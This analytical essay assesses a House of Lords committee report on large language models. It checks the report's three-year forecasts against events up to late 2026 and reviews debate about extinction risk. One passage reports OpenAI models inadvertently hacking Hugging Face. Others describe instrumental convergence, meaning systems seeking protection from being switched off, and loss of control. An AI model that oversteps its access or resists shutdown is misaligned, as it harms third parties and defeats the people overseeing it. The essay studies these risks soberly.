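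The executive summary is more dismissive of existential risk than the chapter it summarises. It calls wider concerns about the risk "exaggerated", a word that Chapter 5 does not use. In the chapter, the committee accepted that the likelihood was above zero, noted that some experts were worried, hoped that concern would decline as understanding grew, and said that the government had a duty to monitor all eventualities. Showing that a concern is exaggerated requires comparing how large people think the risk is with how large it really is. The chapter quotes no worried expert's estimate of the chance of extinction, so it gives little support for the stronger word. Parliament's web page about the report, *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future*, gives a third version, that "a robot apocalypse is not likely".

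### An illustration of likelihood and expected loss

The committee never calculated expected loss, which is the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it might kill. The example below calculates it with invented numbers to show how the choice of method can change the ranking.

| Invented event | Deaths if it happens | Chance within three years | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 80% | 80 |
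| Catastrophic, near the threshold | 1,500 | 2% | 30 |
| Catastrophic, far above it | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 |

The moderate event is the most likely of the three. Its expected deaths are higher than the smaller catastrophe's and far lower than the larger one's. A catastrophe with a 2 per cent chance of happening would have more expected deaths than the moderate event if it killed more than 4,000 people. One that killed 50,000 would need only a chance of about one in 600. The scale has no upper limit, so knowing only that an event is catastrophic and unlikely is not enough to tell whether it matters more than a likely, moderate one. Several moderate events could also add up to a large total.

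The committee's ranking rests on how likely and how immediate the harms are, and the chapter does not show that near-term risks carry greater expected harm. Government planners take improbable dangers into account. The National Security Risk Assessment, the classified exercise behind the public register, generally includes risks with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year, according to guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). A "remote chance" of 5 per cent over three years is about 1.7 per cent a year, roughly 1,700 times that threshold. The phrase also covers far smaller odds, so it is a poor guide to whether a risk deserves attention.

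A better defence of the committee's ranking is that the government already knows how to fight fraud and abuse and can do more of it now, whereas nobody knows which measures would most reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That is a good reason for work on catastrophic risk to begin with research, as the committee proposed, but a weaker reason to call the larger fears exaggerated.

### No warning signs and no cause for panic

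According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript for 28 November 2023, Baroness Fraser asked McLean whether the UK had credible warning indicators for AI, like those for pandemics. McLean said it could not have them yet, because nobody had "an engineer's description" of the path from the present to a catastrophe. By contrast, she said she could have explained in detail what would have to happen for a swine flu case recorded in the UK the previous day to become a pandemic. For AI, the new Safety Institute would first have to describe what might go wrong and then find ways of measuring it that other scientists could reproduce. She said reproducing results was not yet a tradition in this field.

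McLean compared the Institute's position to the earliest stage of testing a medicine. Drug developers start with test tubes, then usually move to animals, and then to a very small number of people. The Institute still had to invent the AI equivalents of these steps. She thought the government was well placed to identify risks, but said opinions varied so widely partly because there was little evidence. She expected the next round of very large models to settle some of the disagreement.

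The committee concluded that there was "no cause for panic", but that this "intelligence blind spot" needed attention. The two statements are compatible because missing indicators do not make a catastrophe more likely, but they make any estimate of its likelihood, including the committee's own, less reliable.

The case for calm therefore rested mainly on the view of witnesses and researchers that existing models lacked the necessary abilities. This was reasonable evidence about the models of 2023 but a weaker guide to the next three years, because the committee also saw a "realistic possibility" of unexpected leaps in capability and said they were difficult to forecast. "No cause for panic" is best read as advice on how to behave, because the evidence was not strong enough to support it as a finding about the size of the danger.

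To address the gap, the committee asked the Institute to publish, "as an immediate priority", an assessment of the engineering paths to catastrophe and their warning signs. The Institute should then set out plans for reducing the risks and ways to encourage developers to build systems that were safe by design.

### The government's reply

The committee had asked the government to publish a taxonomy and register of AI risks, preferably aligned with the National Security Risk Assessment. Donelan's April reply to Stowell partly met this request (Donelan, 2024). The Central AI Risk Function, a team in DSIT, already ran an AI Risk Register covering immediate and catastrophic risks, including misuse and bias. The team was working with the Cabinet Office to make the register consistent with the national assessment, and planned to consult on its risk framework that spring.

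The government's reply, however, did not promise to publish the register. Publication mattered because the committee had complained that, without a publicly agreed framework, it was difficult to judge how serious the risks were and which should come first. A register that only officials can read may improve government decisions, but it does not let Parliament check them. The government also defined catastrophic risks as those that could lead to "widespread and extreme impacts", without the numerical thresholds the committee had used.

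Donelan gave no direct answer on warning indicators. The government answered this recommendation together with thirteen others, and neither accepted nor rejected the request for a published assessment. It said that the Institute was building the capacity to test models for misuse in cyber, biological and chemical attacks, for loss of control and for harm to society. It also cited a forthcoming international scientific report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Warning indicators could be based on such tests, but someone would still have to decide which results should cause alarm and how to respond.

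When the Lords debated the report in November 2024, Stowell welcomed the government's steps on the risk register, according to Hansard. But she said better early warning indicators were still needed, especially as AI systems became able to direct themselves. Lord Knight, who had joined the committee after the inquiry, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent but thought the risk needed a regulatory response. He told the House that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, a stronger statement than the committee's own. Lord Strasburger said he was deeply worried by the "breakneck pace" of development with so little regulation.

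The Institute has since publicly warned about the outcome that the committee considered most distant. In the House of Lords' *Superintelligent AI* exchange of January 2026, a peer quoted the Institute's statement that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" over advanced systems. The indicators that the committee requested would still be needed to show whether that possible outcome was getting closer.

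## The report's three-year forecasts compared with events

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made forecasts for the three years to February 2027. About two months of that period remain, and its forecasts about the general direction of the technology have mostly been correct. It was least accurate on cyber security, where models gained abilities well beyond the modest improvements it described, although the damage has not yet followed. Some rows in the table have two verdicts because a model can acquire a dangerous ability long before anyone uses it to do harm.

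| Forecast | Paragraph | What happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced models could cost $600 million to $3 billion to develop | 17 | Developers rarely published full costs | Cannot yet be judged |
| Open access models will spread but are unlikely to overtake the best closed ones | 20 | Closed models led in tests of cyber ability | Borne out in cyber security |
| Models struggle with multi-step tasks, but some improvement is highly likely | 22 | A model carried out a whole simulated cyber-attack by itself | Borne out |
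| Unexpected, game-changing leaps are a realistic possibility | 24 | Models found new weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | Borne out |
| Some automation of AI development may occur | 25 | An AI agent sped up software used to train Google's models | Borne out |
| Imminent, widespread unemployment is not plausible | 63–66 | UK unemployment rose by about one percentage point by late 2025 | Borne out |
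| LLMs make cyber-attackers more efficient, without a leap in capability | 116 | Models became much better at exploiting software flaws, but officials had seen no matching rise in attacks | Capability: not borne out. Harm: borne out so far |
| Synthetic child abuse imagery will spread and could overwhelm the police | 120–121 | AI-generated videos multiplied | Spread: borne out. Worst case: cannot yet be judged |
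| AI disinformation will spread and could undermine a national election | 122–125 | Fakes circulated in 2024, but the losing side accepted the result | Spread: borne out. Worst case: did not happen |
| A biological attack would still require expertise, materials and probably a laboratory | 132 | Novices using mid-2025 models did no better at a chain of laboratory tasks | Borne out for mid-2025 models; cannot yet be judged for later ones |
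| Catastrophic events are not likely | 140 | No such event in the UK is publicly known | Borne out so far |

Several of these forecasts could hardly have been wrong. The committee wrote that some automation "may occur" and that costs "could reach" a range whose upper end is five times the lower. If a "realistic possibility" of a leap meant a little under 50 per cent, it was compatible with either outcome. The worst cases for abuse imagery and elections were scenarios to plan for, so the committee was not wrong if they did not happen. The committee did risk being wrong when it called outcomes "unlikely", "not likely" or "not plausible", and when it said near-term cyber harm would be minor to moderate.

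### Costs, open models, automation and jobs

The cost forecast came from Epoch's written evidence. It is hard to check because developers seldom publish what a model cost, and the figure depends on what they count. The cost of the final training run alone is much lower than a total that includes failed experiments, salaries and data centres. The committee noted that infrastructure could add substantially to Epoch's estimate.

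The committee expected open models to lag behind the best closed models on a broad set of tests but to be good enough for many users. The evidence from cyber security fits both parts of this forecast. The two models that stood out in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of about fifteen cyber security tests, were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed. But the start-up AISLE said that even some small open models could recognise several of the software flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

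In paragraph 22, the committee listed failure at multi-step tasks as a weakness of the models of 2023 and thought some improvement within three years was highly likely. The AI Security Institute tests this ability with "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to find and carry out a whole sequence of attacks without help. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of them, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On a similar test by the security firm Irregular, Epoch AI recorded success rates of 16.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 36.7 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5. By June 2026, models were improving quickly at long tasks but still failing most of the hardest ones.

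The committee described automated AI development as "using AI to build AI". Google DeepMind reported an early example in May 2025, when its coding agent AlphaEvolve made a piece of software used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster and cut the model's total training time by 1 per cent. The saving was small, but the forecast required only that an AI system help to build another AI system. The committee also warned that this would leave fewer humans involved in the process, but did not return to the point in its chapter on risk.

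On employment, the committee found no plausible evidence that AI would soon cause mass unemployment, though it thought some disruption likely. The Office for National Statistics put UK unemployment at about 4 per cent in early 2024 and just over 5 per cent in late 2025. AI is only one possible cause of this rise, which falls short of widespread unemployment across all sectors. In a less noticed warning that may prove more important, the committee feared that automating junior tasks would make it harder for people to start a career (paragraph 64). In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work. This pattern matches the committee's warning and would barely show in a national unemployment rate, though the data are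 American and cannot rule out every other explanation.

The main part of the forecast about child sexual abuse imagery has come true. The committee cited a June 2023 prediction by the Stanford Internet Observatory that realistic images would become significantly easier to generate within a year, and the Internet Watch Foundation's reply that this was already happening. In the first half of 2025, the foundation found 1,286 AI-generated videos of abuse, compared with two in the same period of 2024. Assessing whether the police are overwhelmed would require figures on how long investigators need to tell real children from synthetic ones and how many victims they fail to reach as a result, not just a count of videos.

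### Cyber security

The committee based its view of near-term cyber risk largely on Chris Anley's evidence that LLMs made attackers more efficient but did not greatly expand what they could do. Anley was describing the models of September 2023. The committee applied his description to the next three years, although it did not rule out a sudden advance.

The advance came in the third year, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The general-purpose model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It gave selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software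 first.

A developer's claim that its product is too dangerous to sell also serves as advertising, so independent tests matter. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute described the model as a step up in a field that was already moving fast, with significant improvement on multi-step attacks. Quinn, a technology journalist, reported that the model could break into vulnerable networks by itself much faster than a person could, but that the Institute could not determine whether it could meaningfully attack well-defended ones.

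Epoch AI reached a more precise answer by separating two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it. Exploiting a flaw means working out exactly what input will make the program crash or run the attacker's own code. Epoch AI combined the available test results, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index and compared each new model with the trend since early 2025. It showed a leap in exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

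The evidence on finding flaws is weaker, although it looks more dramatic. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credits for using the model, and suddenly spending that much on a search will uncover more flaws with almost any good tool. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models had also been very good at finding flaws, and that the new one was probably better mainly at judging which were real and which were serious.

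Anley's distinction between efficiency and new capability still holds, but different parts of the field now fall on each side of it. Finding flaws has become cheaper and faster, much as the committee expected. Models have abruptly become better at writing working exploits, which used to require a specialist. The advance is not limited to Anthropic. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cyber security and that only trusted testers would at first be able to use its strongest abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

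Cryptography is the clearest case of something qualitatively new. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on two algorithms. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use.

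Less than five months later, that last reassurance no longer applied. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had always been there. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, were not affected. The companies are nevertheless moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, having previously planned to take several years.

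Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed two days earlier that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. The agency kept its existing timetable, under which the most important systems should move to it by the end of 2030, more than three years after the two companies expect to finish. Some of the gap may exist because banks and hospitals find it harder than AI companies to replace old equipment.

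The committee's forecast of harm has proved more accurate than its description of capability. When NCSC chief executive Richard Horne launched the agency's annual review in November 2026, he predicted an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He said the danger was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale. As evidence, officials cited the large number of software fixes, including more than a thousand in one month for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which much of the internet runs. They had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks that used such flaws, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

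In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged, much as the committee had, that AI was highly likely to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but unlikely to change their basic goals. Its conclusion was much more urgent. Britain should be ready for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and China was probably the best equipped to mount one, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). Most of that period falls after the committee's forecast expires.

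The committee's reasoning was weakest where it treated "more efficient" as if it meant "less serious". An attacker who can test thousands of organisations at once may do far more damage than a skilled criminal could in 2023, even with the same techniques. Horne blamed the exposure on years of "tech on the cheap" (quoted by Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*). If he is right, the harm depends at least as much on how quickly organisations repair their systems as on what the next model can do. The committee's advice to expand existing defences quickly has therefore held up better than its estimate of the danger.

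Some harm has already occurred, and not all of it came from criminals. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, noted that the International AI Safety Report discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 but described real incidents in 2026, including partly autonomous attacks by states using AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, whose policy director had appeared before the committee, and OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Almost all the committee's near-term scenarios had assumed that someone with bad intentions would be directing the AI.

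### Biological weapons

The committee thought that a biological attacker with an LLM would still need expertise, materials and probably a laboratory. The best public test of the need for expertise is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The trial gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had to teach themselves tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI tools. The others could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous questions switched off.

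Only four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and beginners could not always tell. Over the eight weeks, the people using LLMs became less confident in them, while those without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

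The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the LLM group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with LLMs got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the event, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. A modest benefit fits these results better than none, and a very large one looks unlikely.

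The trial gives the committee's forecast good but partial support. It supplied the laboratory and the materials, which removed two of the three barriers the committee had named, and the third, the need for practical skill, still stopped almost everybody. But the committee thought this kind of help would appeal to sophisticated terrorist groups and hostile states, whose members need not be novices. The researchers suggest that trained people may get more out of a model because they can spot its errors and ask better questions. They also warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and the models they tested are now well over a year old.

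The Frontier Model Forum, one of the two funders named in the study, is an industry body led by large AI developers, which might prefer a reassuring result. Funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main measure of success in advance, and the people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. These precautions make it hard to see how a funder could have steered the outcome.

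Anthropic has used a more cautious test when deciding how to release its models. In May 2025 it put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Models from the same series were among those available in the trial. The two findings are compatible because Hong and colleagues measured the average effect on beginners, which was small or uncertain, while Anthropic asked whether it could rule out a serious effect on anyone with basic technical training. Even a small chance of success matters when a single success could kill thousands of people, and an average over 153 students is weak evidence of how much a model would help the most capable and determined would-be attacker.

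### Disinformation and the 2024 election

The disinformation forecast had the earliest deadline, because a general election was due by January 2025. The committee quoted the NCSC's prediction that LLMs would "almost certainly" be used to generate fabricated content, that realistic bots would make that content easier to spread, and that deepfake campaigns would probably become more advanced before the vote.

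Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute counted 16 cases in which AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes went viral during the campaign for the election of 4 July 2024. They found no evidence that such material had changed the result. They were more worried about its side effects, such as abuse directed at the politicians it depicted and people's growing uncertainty about whether genuine material was real. The prediction that people would fabricate content was correct, but the committee's worst case, a lasting dispute over the result, did not occur, as the governing party accepted its defeat.

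The count of sixteen is small given how much alarm the threat had caused, but it covers only material that spread widely and that researchers could identify as AI-generated. Convincing text is much harder to trace than a faked video, and nobody can count what people pass on in private messages. The election was also an easy test of the country's defences, because Labour won by such a wide margin that a few thousand misled voters could not have changed who governed. A single well-timed fake might matter a great deal in a close contest.

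Lyric Jain's estimate that a $10 million campaign could now be run for $1,000 concerned only the cost of producing disinformation. For disinformation to affect an election, people also have to see it, believe it and vote differently as a result. A 10,000-fold fall in the cost of production therefore need not have a similar effect on votes. The committee was right to want better defences before an election, but it had much stronger evidence that fakes would be cheap to make than that they would change votes.

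The next general election is not due until 2029, so unless one comes early, 2024 will remain the only national vote within the forecast period. By the next election, campaigners and hostile states will be able to use far better models than those of 2024, and one quiet election is weak evidence that the next will also be quiet.

### The absence of a catastrophe

The committee's most important forecast was that AI would probably not cause a catastrophe within three years. So far it has been right. No event linked to AI is publicly known to have killed more than 1,000 people in the UK or caused tens of billions of pounds of damage there.

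How much credit the committee deserves depends on why no disaster happened. In biology, the models of mid-2025 still appear to have lacked much of the practical usefulness that a novice would need, which was the committee's stated reason for being calm. But in cyber security, models by 2026 could write exploits and complete some simulated attacks by themselves, two of the component abilities in the committee's scenario for destructive cyber tools. Nobody has used them to cause a disaster, perhaps partly because Anthropic and OpenAI kept their strongest models from the general public or told a government about dangerous discoveries before anyone else. Those were largely the companies' own decisions, and the committee had called it naive to rely on voluntary commitments from a few firms.

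## How AI safety researchers received the report

Few, if any, AI safety researchers seem to have published a detailed response to the committee's report. Many argued about extreme risk throughout 2023 and after the report came out, and it is easy to find some who disagree with views like the committee's, but their arguments were mostly part of that wider debate rather than responses to the report.

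Some of the obvious people to look to for a reaction gave evidence before the report was published. Stuart Russell gave his in September 2023. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, appeared on 17 October, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript. Their evidence shows what they wanted from the committee but not what they thought of its conclusions.

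The lack of responses doesn't mean that safety researchers agreed with the report. The government's response to its White Paper consultation came out four days later and probably mattered more to anyone trying to influence British policy.

The people who responded quickly had interests other than AI safety. On the day the report was published, Air Street Press' *AI and the Future of Britain* summed it up as a call to "reject the safety panic". The venture capital firm behind the piece was founded by Nathan Benaich, who had given evidence. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, began its account with the charge that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of safety. Greenberg's *House of Lords Warns UK Could Miss Out on AI Goldrush* led with the economic opportunity. None of the three opened with compulsory safety tests, the recommendation most likely to please a safety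 researcher.

### What peers said in November 2024

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not taken part in the inquiry, made the most direct criticism of the committee's treatment of extreme risk. In the Lords debate of 21 November 2024, he said he was less worried about misuse of AI than that people might lose control of it. He had once asked Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prize-winning AI pioneer who left Google to warn about the technology, whether there was any good news, and Hinton replied, "It's a good time to be 76". The committee had written of systems pursuing goals "not aligned with human welfare". According to Hansard, Strasburger called this "a very polite way" of saying that they might eliminate or enslave the human race.

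Strasburger's argument applied even if the risk was small. He quoted the astronomer Lord Rees, who compared precautions against disaster to fire insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably never burn down. The comparison explains why a small chance of extinction could justify a large effort, especially as nobody would get a second attempt. It is less helpful for choosing precautions, because insurance has a known price and coverage, whereas nobody in the debate could say which measures would reliably reduce the chance of losing control of AI, or what they would cost.

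Strasburger was not entirely fair to the report. He complained that it gave existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs, but another 19 deal with catastrophic risk and the uncontrolled spread of powerful open models. He also said its reassurance covered only the next three years, but the committee had also made a forecast for the next decade. He had a stronger objection to one sentence, saying he was "not happy to rely on hope" that concerns about existential risk would decline. The committee was also hoping for the wrong thing, because people can become less worried about a danger that has not shrunk.

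Lord Knight agreed with the report's main criticism of the government, that ministers had moved too far towards a narrow view of safety, but he did not accept that fears of extinction are exaggerated. He warned the House about extinction and wanted a more positive vision for LLMs, together with guard-rails like those in medicine and defence.

Lord Griffiths, who served on the committee throughout the inquiry, recalled that its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the outset to focus on the positives and not dwell on the negatives. Griffiths said he had disagreed at the time. He thought politicians needed warnings from scientists inside the field, and gave the example of Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project after learning that Germany had stopped trying to build one. Advice on what to emphasise goes beyond the mainly technical role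 that the committee described for Wooldridge, although Griffiths was recalling it more than a year later and may have simplified it.

Stowell disagreed, saying that the country could not afford to "let fear dominate the conversation" and that the greatest danger was failing to seize the opportunities of AI. She had mentioned biological attacks a minute earlier, so she presumably meant the most likely danger rather than the most severe. Baroness Wheatcroft, also on the committee, warned against a climate of fear too. But Viscount Camrose, who had been the minister for AI during the inquiry and was now in opposition, welcomed the reminder from Strasburger, Griffiths and Lord Kamall that the risks were too serious to treat lightly.

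Strasburger had asked what the government was doing about the risk of losing control of AI. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that experts disagreed. He quoted Yann LeCun, then of Meta, who thought the fears were "preposterously ridiculous", and contrasted his view with Hinton's. He then cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as a more balanced voice who wanted a middle way of managing the technology. Wanting a middle way doesn't settle how likely a disaster is, and Hassabis had also signed a May 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

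Vallance named one body responsible for the question, DSIT's central AI risk function, and said its long-term work must include examining whether "autonomous harm" might emerge. He also promised binding requirements for the few companies building the most advanced models. He did not say which of these measures would help people keep control of such a system.

The House later paid more attention to extreme risk. In January 2026 peers debated whether Britain should push for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. In a personal blog post, *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, Lovkush expressed amazement that the debate had happened and predicted that people who casually dismissed the concerns would soon be on the fringe. The debate shows that the subject had become respectable in the Lords, but not that most peers supported a moratorium.

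### The claim that extreme risk is a distraction

The idea that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms was common well before the report. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In paragraph 45 of its report, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee described a concern that catastrophic risk was dominating the debate about safety, often at the urging of people who had developed the models. Critics said this distracted from copyright infringement, bias and unreliable answers. In paragraph 154 the committee added that several stakeholders thought fears of extinction were diverting effort from limited but more immediate risks, and attention from the opportunities.

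These complaints sound alike but would lead to different policies. Someone worried about biased recruitment software wants ministers to do more about the harms of AI. Andreessen Horowitz, which the committee cited for the argument, wanted to stop large companies from using "speculative claims of AI risk" to protect themselves from competition. If ministers stopped thinking about extinction, they could spend the time on discrimination or on helping start-ups, but either choice would probably disappoint one of these critics. The committee told the government to avoid both kinds of distraction but did not discuss how the two complaints might conflict.

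The argument works only if extreme risk takes time or money away from more immediate problems. That could easily happen in a small government department, but alarm about AI can also persuade ministers to hire experts and pay attention to the whole subject. Russell described something similar in September 2023, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee transcript. He said the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March, which called for a pause on developing models more powerful than GPT-4, had been a wake-up call and that governments had responded very quickly.

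### Evidence on distraction

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. They registered their plans in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then measured participants' concern about different risks.

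The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than existential risk to begin with. This is good evidence that frightening headlines don't crowd out the public's other worries.

This is much weaker evidence about government. A member of the public can worry about biased software and extinction at the same time, but a minister who spends a week preparing for a summit cannot spend that week on something else. Reading a few headlines also influences people far less than months of lobbying and press coverage. Testing the committee's version of the claim would require evidence about budgets, officials' time and laws, and about what the government would have done if nobody had raised extinction.

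Erich Grunewald, an AI policy researcher, tried a broader test in December 2023. He looked at policy, internet searches, the social media followings of people who campaign on present harms, and their organisations' funding. He found little sign that interest in existential risk had hurt their campaigns, but his comparison could not show how much faster the campaigns might have grown without that interest. He was also sympathetic to concern about existential risk, and critics might have chosen different measures.

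The report's British spending figures are mixed. The AI Safety Institute was to receive about £400 million by the end of the decade, about a thousand times the £400,000 given to a government competition to make AI fairer. But this compares years of funding for an institution with a single competition. The Institute was also supposed to study harms to society, so its whole budget should not count as spending on extreme risk. Ministers had also announced £1.4 billion for computing power in 2023, more than three times the Institute's planned total, so it is hard to argue from these sums that safety had used up the money for pursuing AI's opportunities.

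Parliament also acted on present harms. The Online Safety Act, which requires internet companies to act against illegal material such as child abuse images, became law six days before the AI Safety Summit opened. But the government had been working on it for years, so its passage is weak evidence of where ministers were directing new effort in 2023.

The critics' best evidence is about the government's focus. Ministers disbanded two advisory bodies with broader interests while they were building up their work on safety. Camrose told the committee that ministers wanted greater agility and had not lost interest in responsible innovation, but he admitted that the tone of the government's work had swung between innovation and risk. Wendy Hall thought that skills, industry's adoption of AI and support for disrupted sectors were slipping as priorities. If she was right, concern about safety had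 mainly displaced economic policy, so her evidence is weaker support for the claim that it displaced work on bias or abuse.

The critics were nevertheless right that the government had not done enough about present harms. It would not tell the committee whether it was expanding its defences against near-term security risks. But it is doubtful whether fear of extinction caused this neglect. Biased systems were in widespread use long before ministers began to talk about existential risk, and developers' weak commercial incentives or a shortage of expertise could explain the neglect just as well.

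### "Exaggerated" and the views of AI researchers

The committee's executive summary called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". A month earlier, Katja Grace and colleagues had published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in autumn 2023, while the committee was still hearing witnesses. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

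These answers do not contradict the committee's forecasts, which covered three and ten years. The survey's questions about extinction either had no deadline or covered a century, so a researcher could think a disaster highly unlikely before 2034 and still put the eventual chance at 5 per cent. But the word "exaggerated" has no time limit, and the survey is evidence against it. The committee does not mention the survey in its section on existential risk. It cites the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction only for comparing possible impacts with pandemics and nuclear war, and does not say that the signatories included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

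The survey also suggests that people who build AI can worry about more than one kind of harm. Eighty-six per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other harm listed.

A survey of researchers is a poor way to measure the danger itself. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and knowing how to build a model does not make someone good at predicting its effects. The answers also changed greatly with the wording. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but gave the same chance of machines being able to do every occupation only by 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job soon afterwards, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

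Other forecasters have given lower numbers. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent. AI specialists in the same tournament put it at 3 per cent, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. These estimates give some support to the committee's scepticism, but both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. This error makes the lower extinction estimate less reassuring, though it does not prove that either group underestimated the danger.

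More recent surveys have not settled the matter. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey by Grace and colleagues, has run it four times, most recently in 2024, and said the results of that round were coming soon. In a 2025 study, Severin Field asked 111 AI experts why they disagreed. About 78 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same useful things, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They may have been less worried because they did not know the arguments, or they may never have studied them because they found the subject implausible.

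Someone who expects human extinction within ten years is far more pessimistic than most of these forecasters. But a person can take the risk seriously without expecting extinction soon, or at all. Even the superforecasters put the chance at about one in 260 this century, and Strasburger's argument for insurance would apply to a risk of that size. The committee needed to say which of these concerns it meant before calling them exaggerated.

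### What the committee and safety researchers both wanted

The executive summary describes concerns about existential risk as exaggerated, but the same passage recommends compulsory safety tests for the most dangerous models and urgent attention to the lack of warning signs. A safety researcher could reject the claim about exaggeration and still welcome both proposals.

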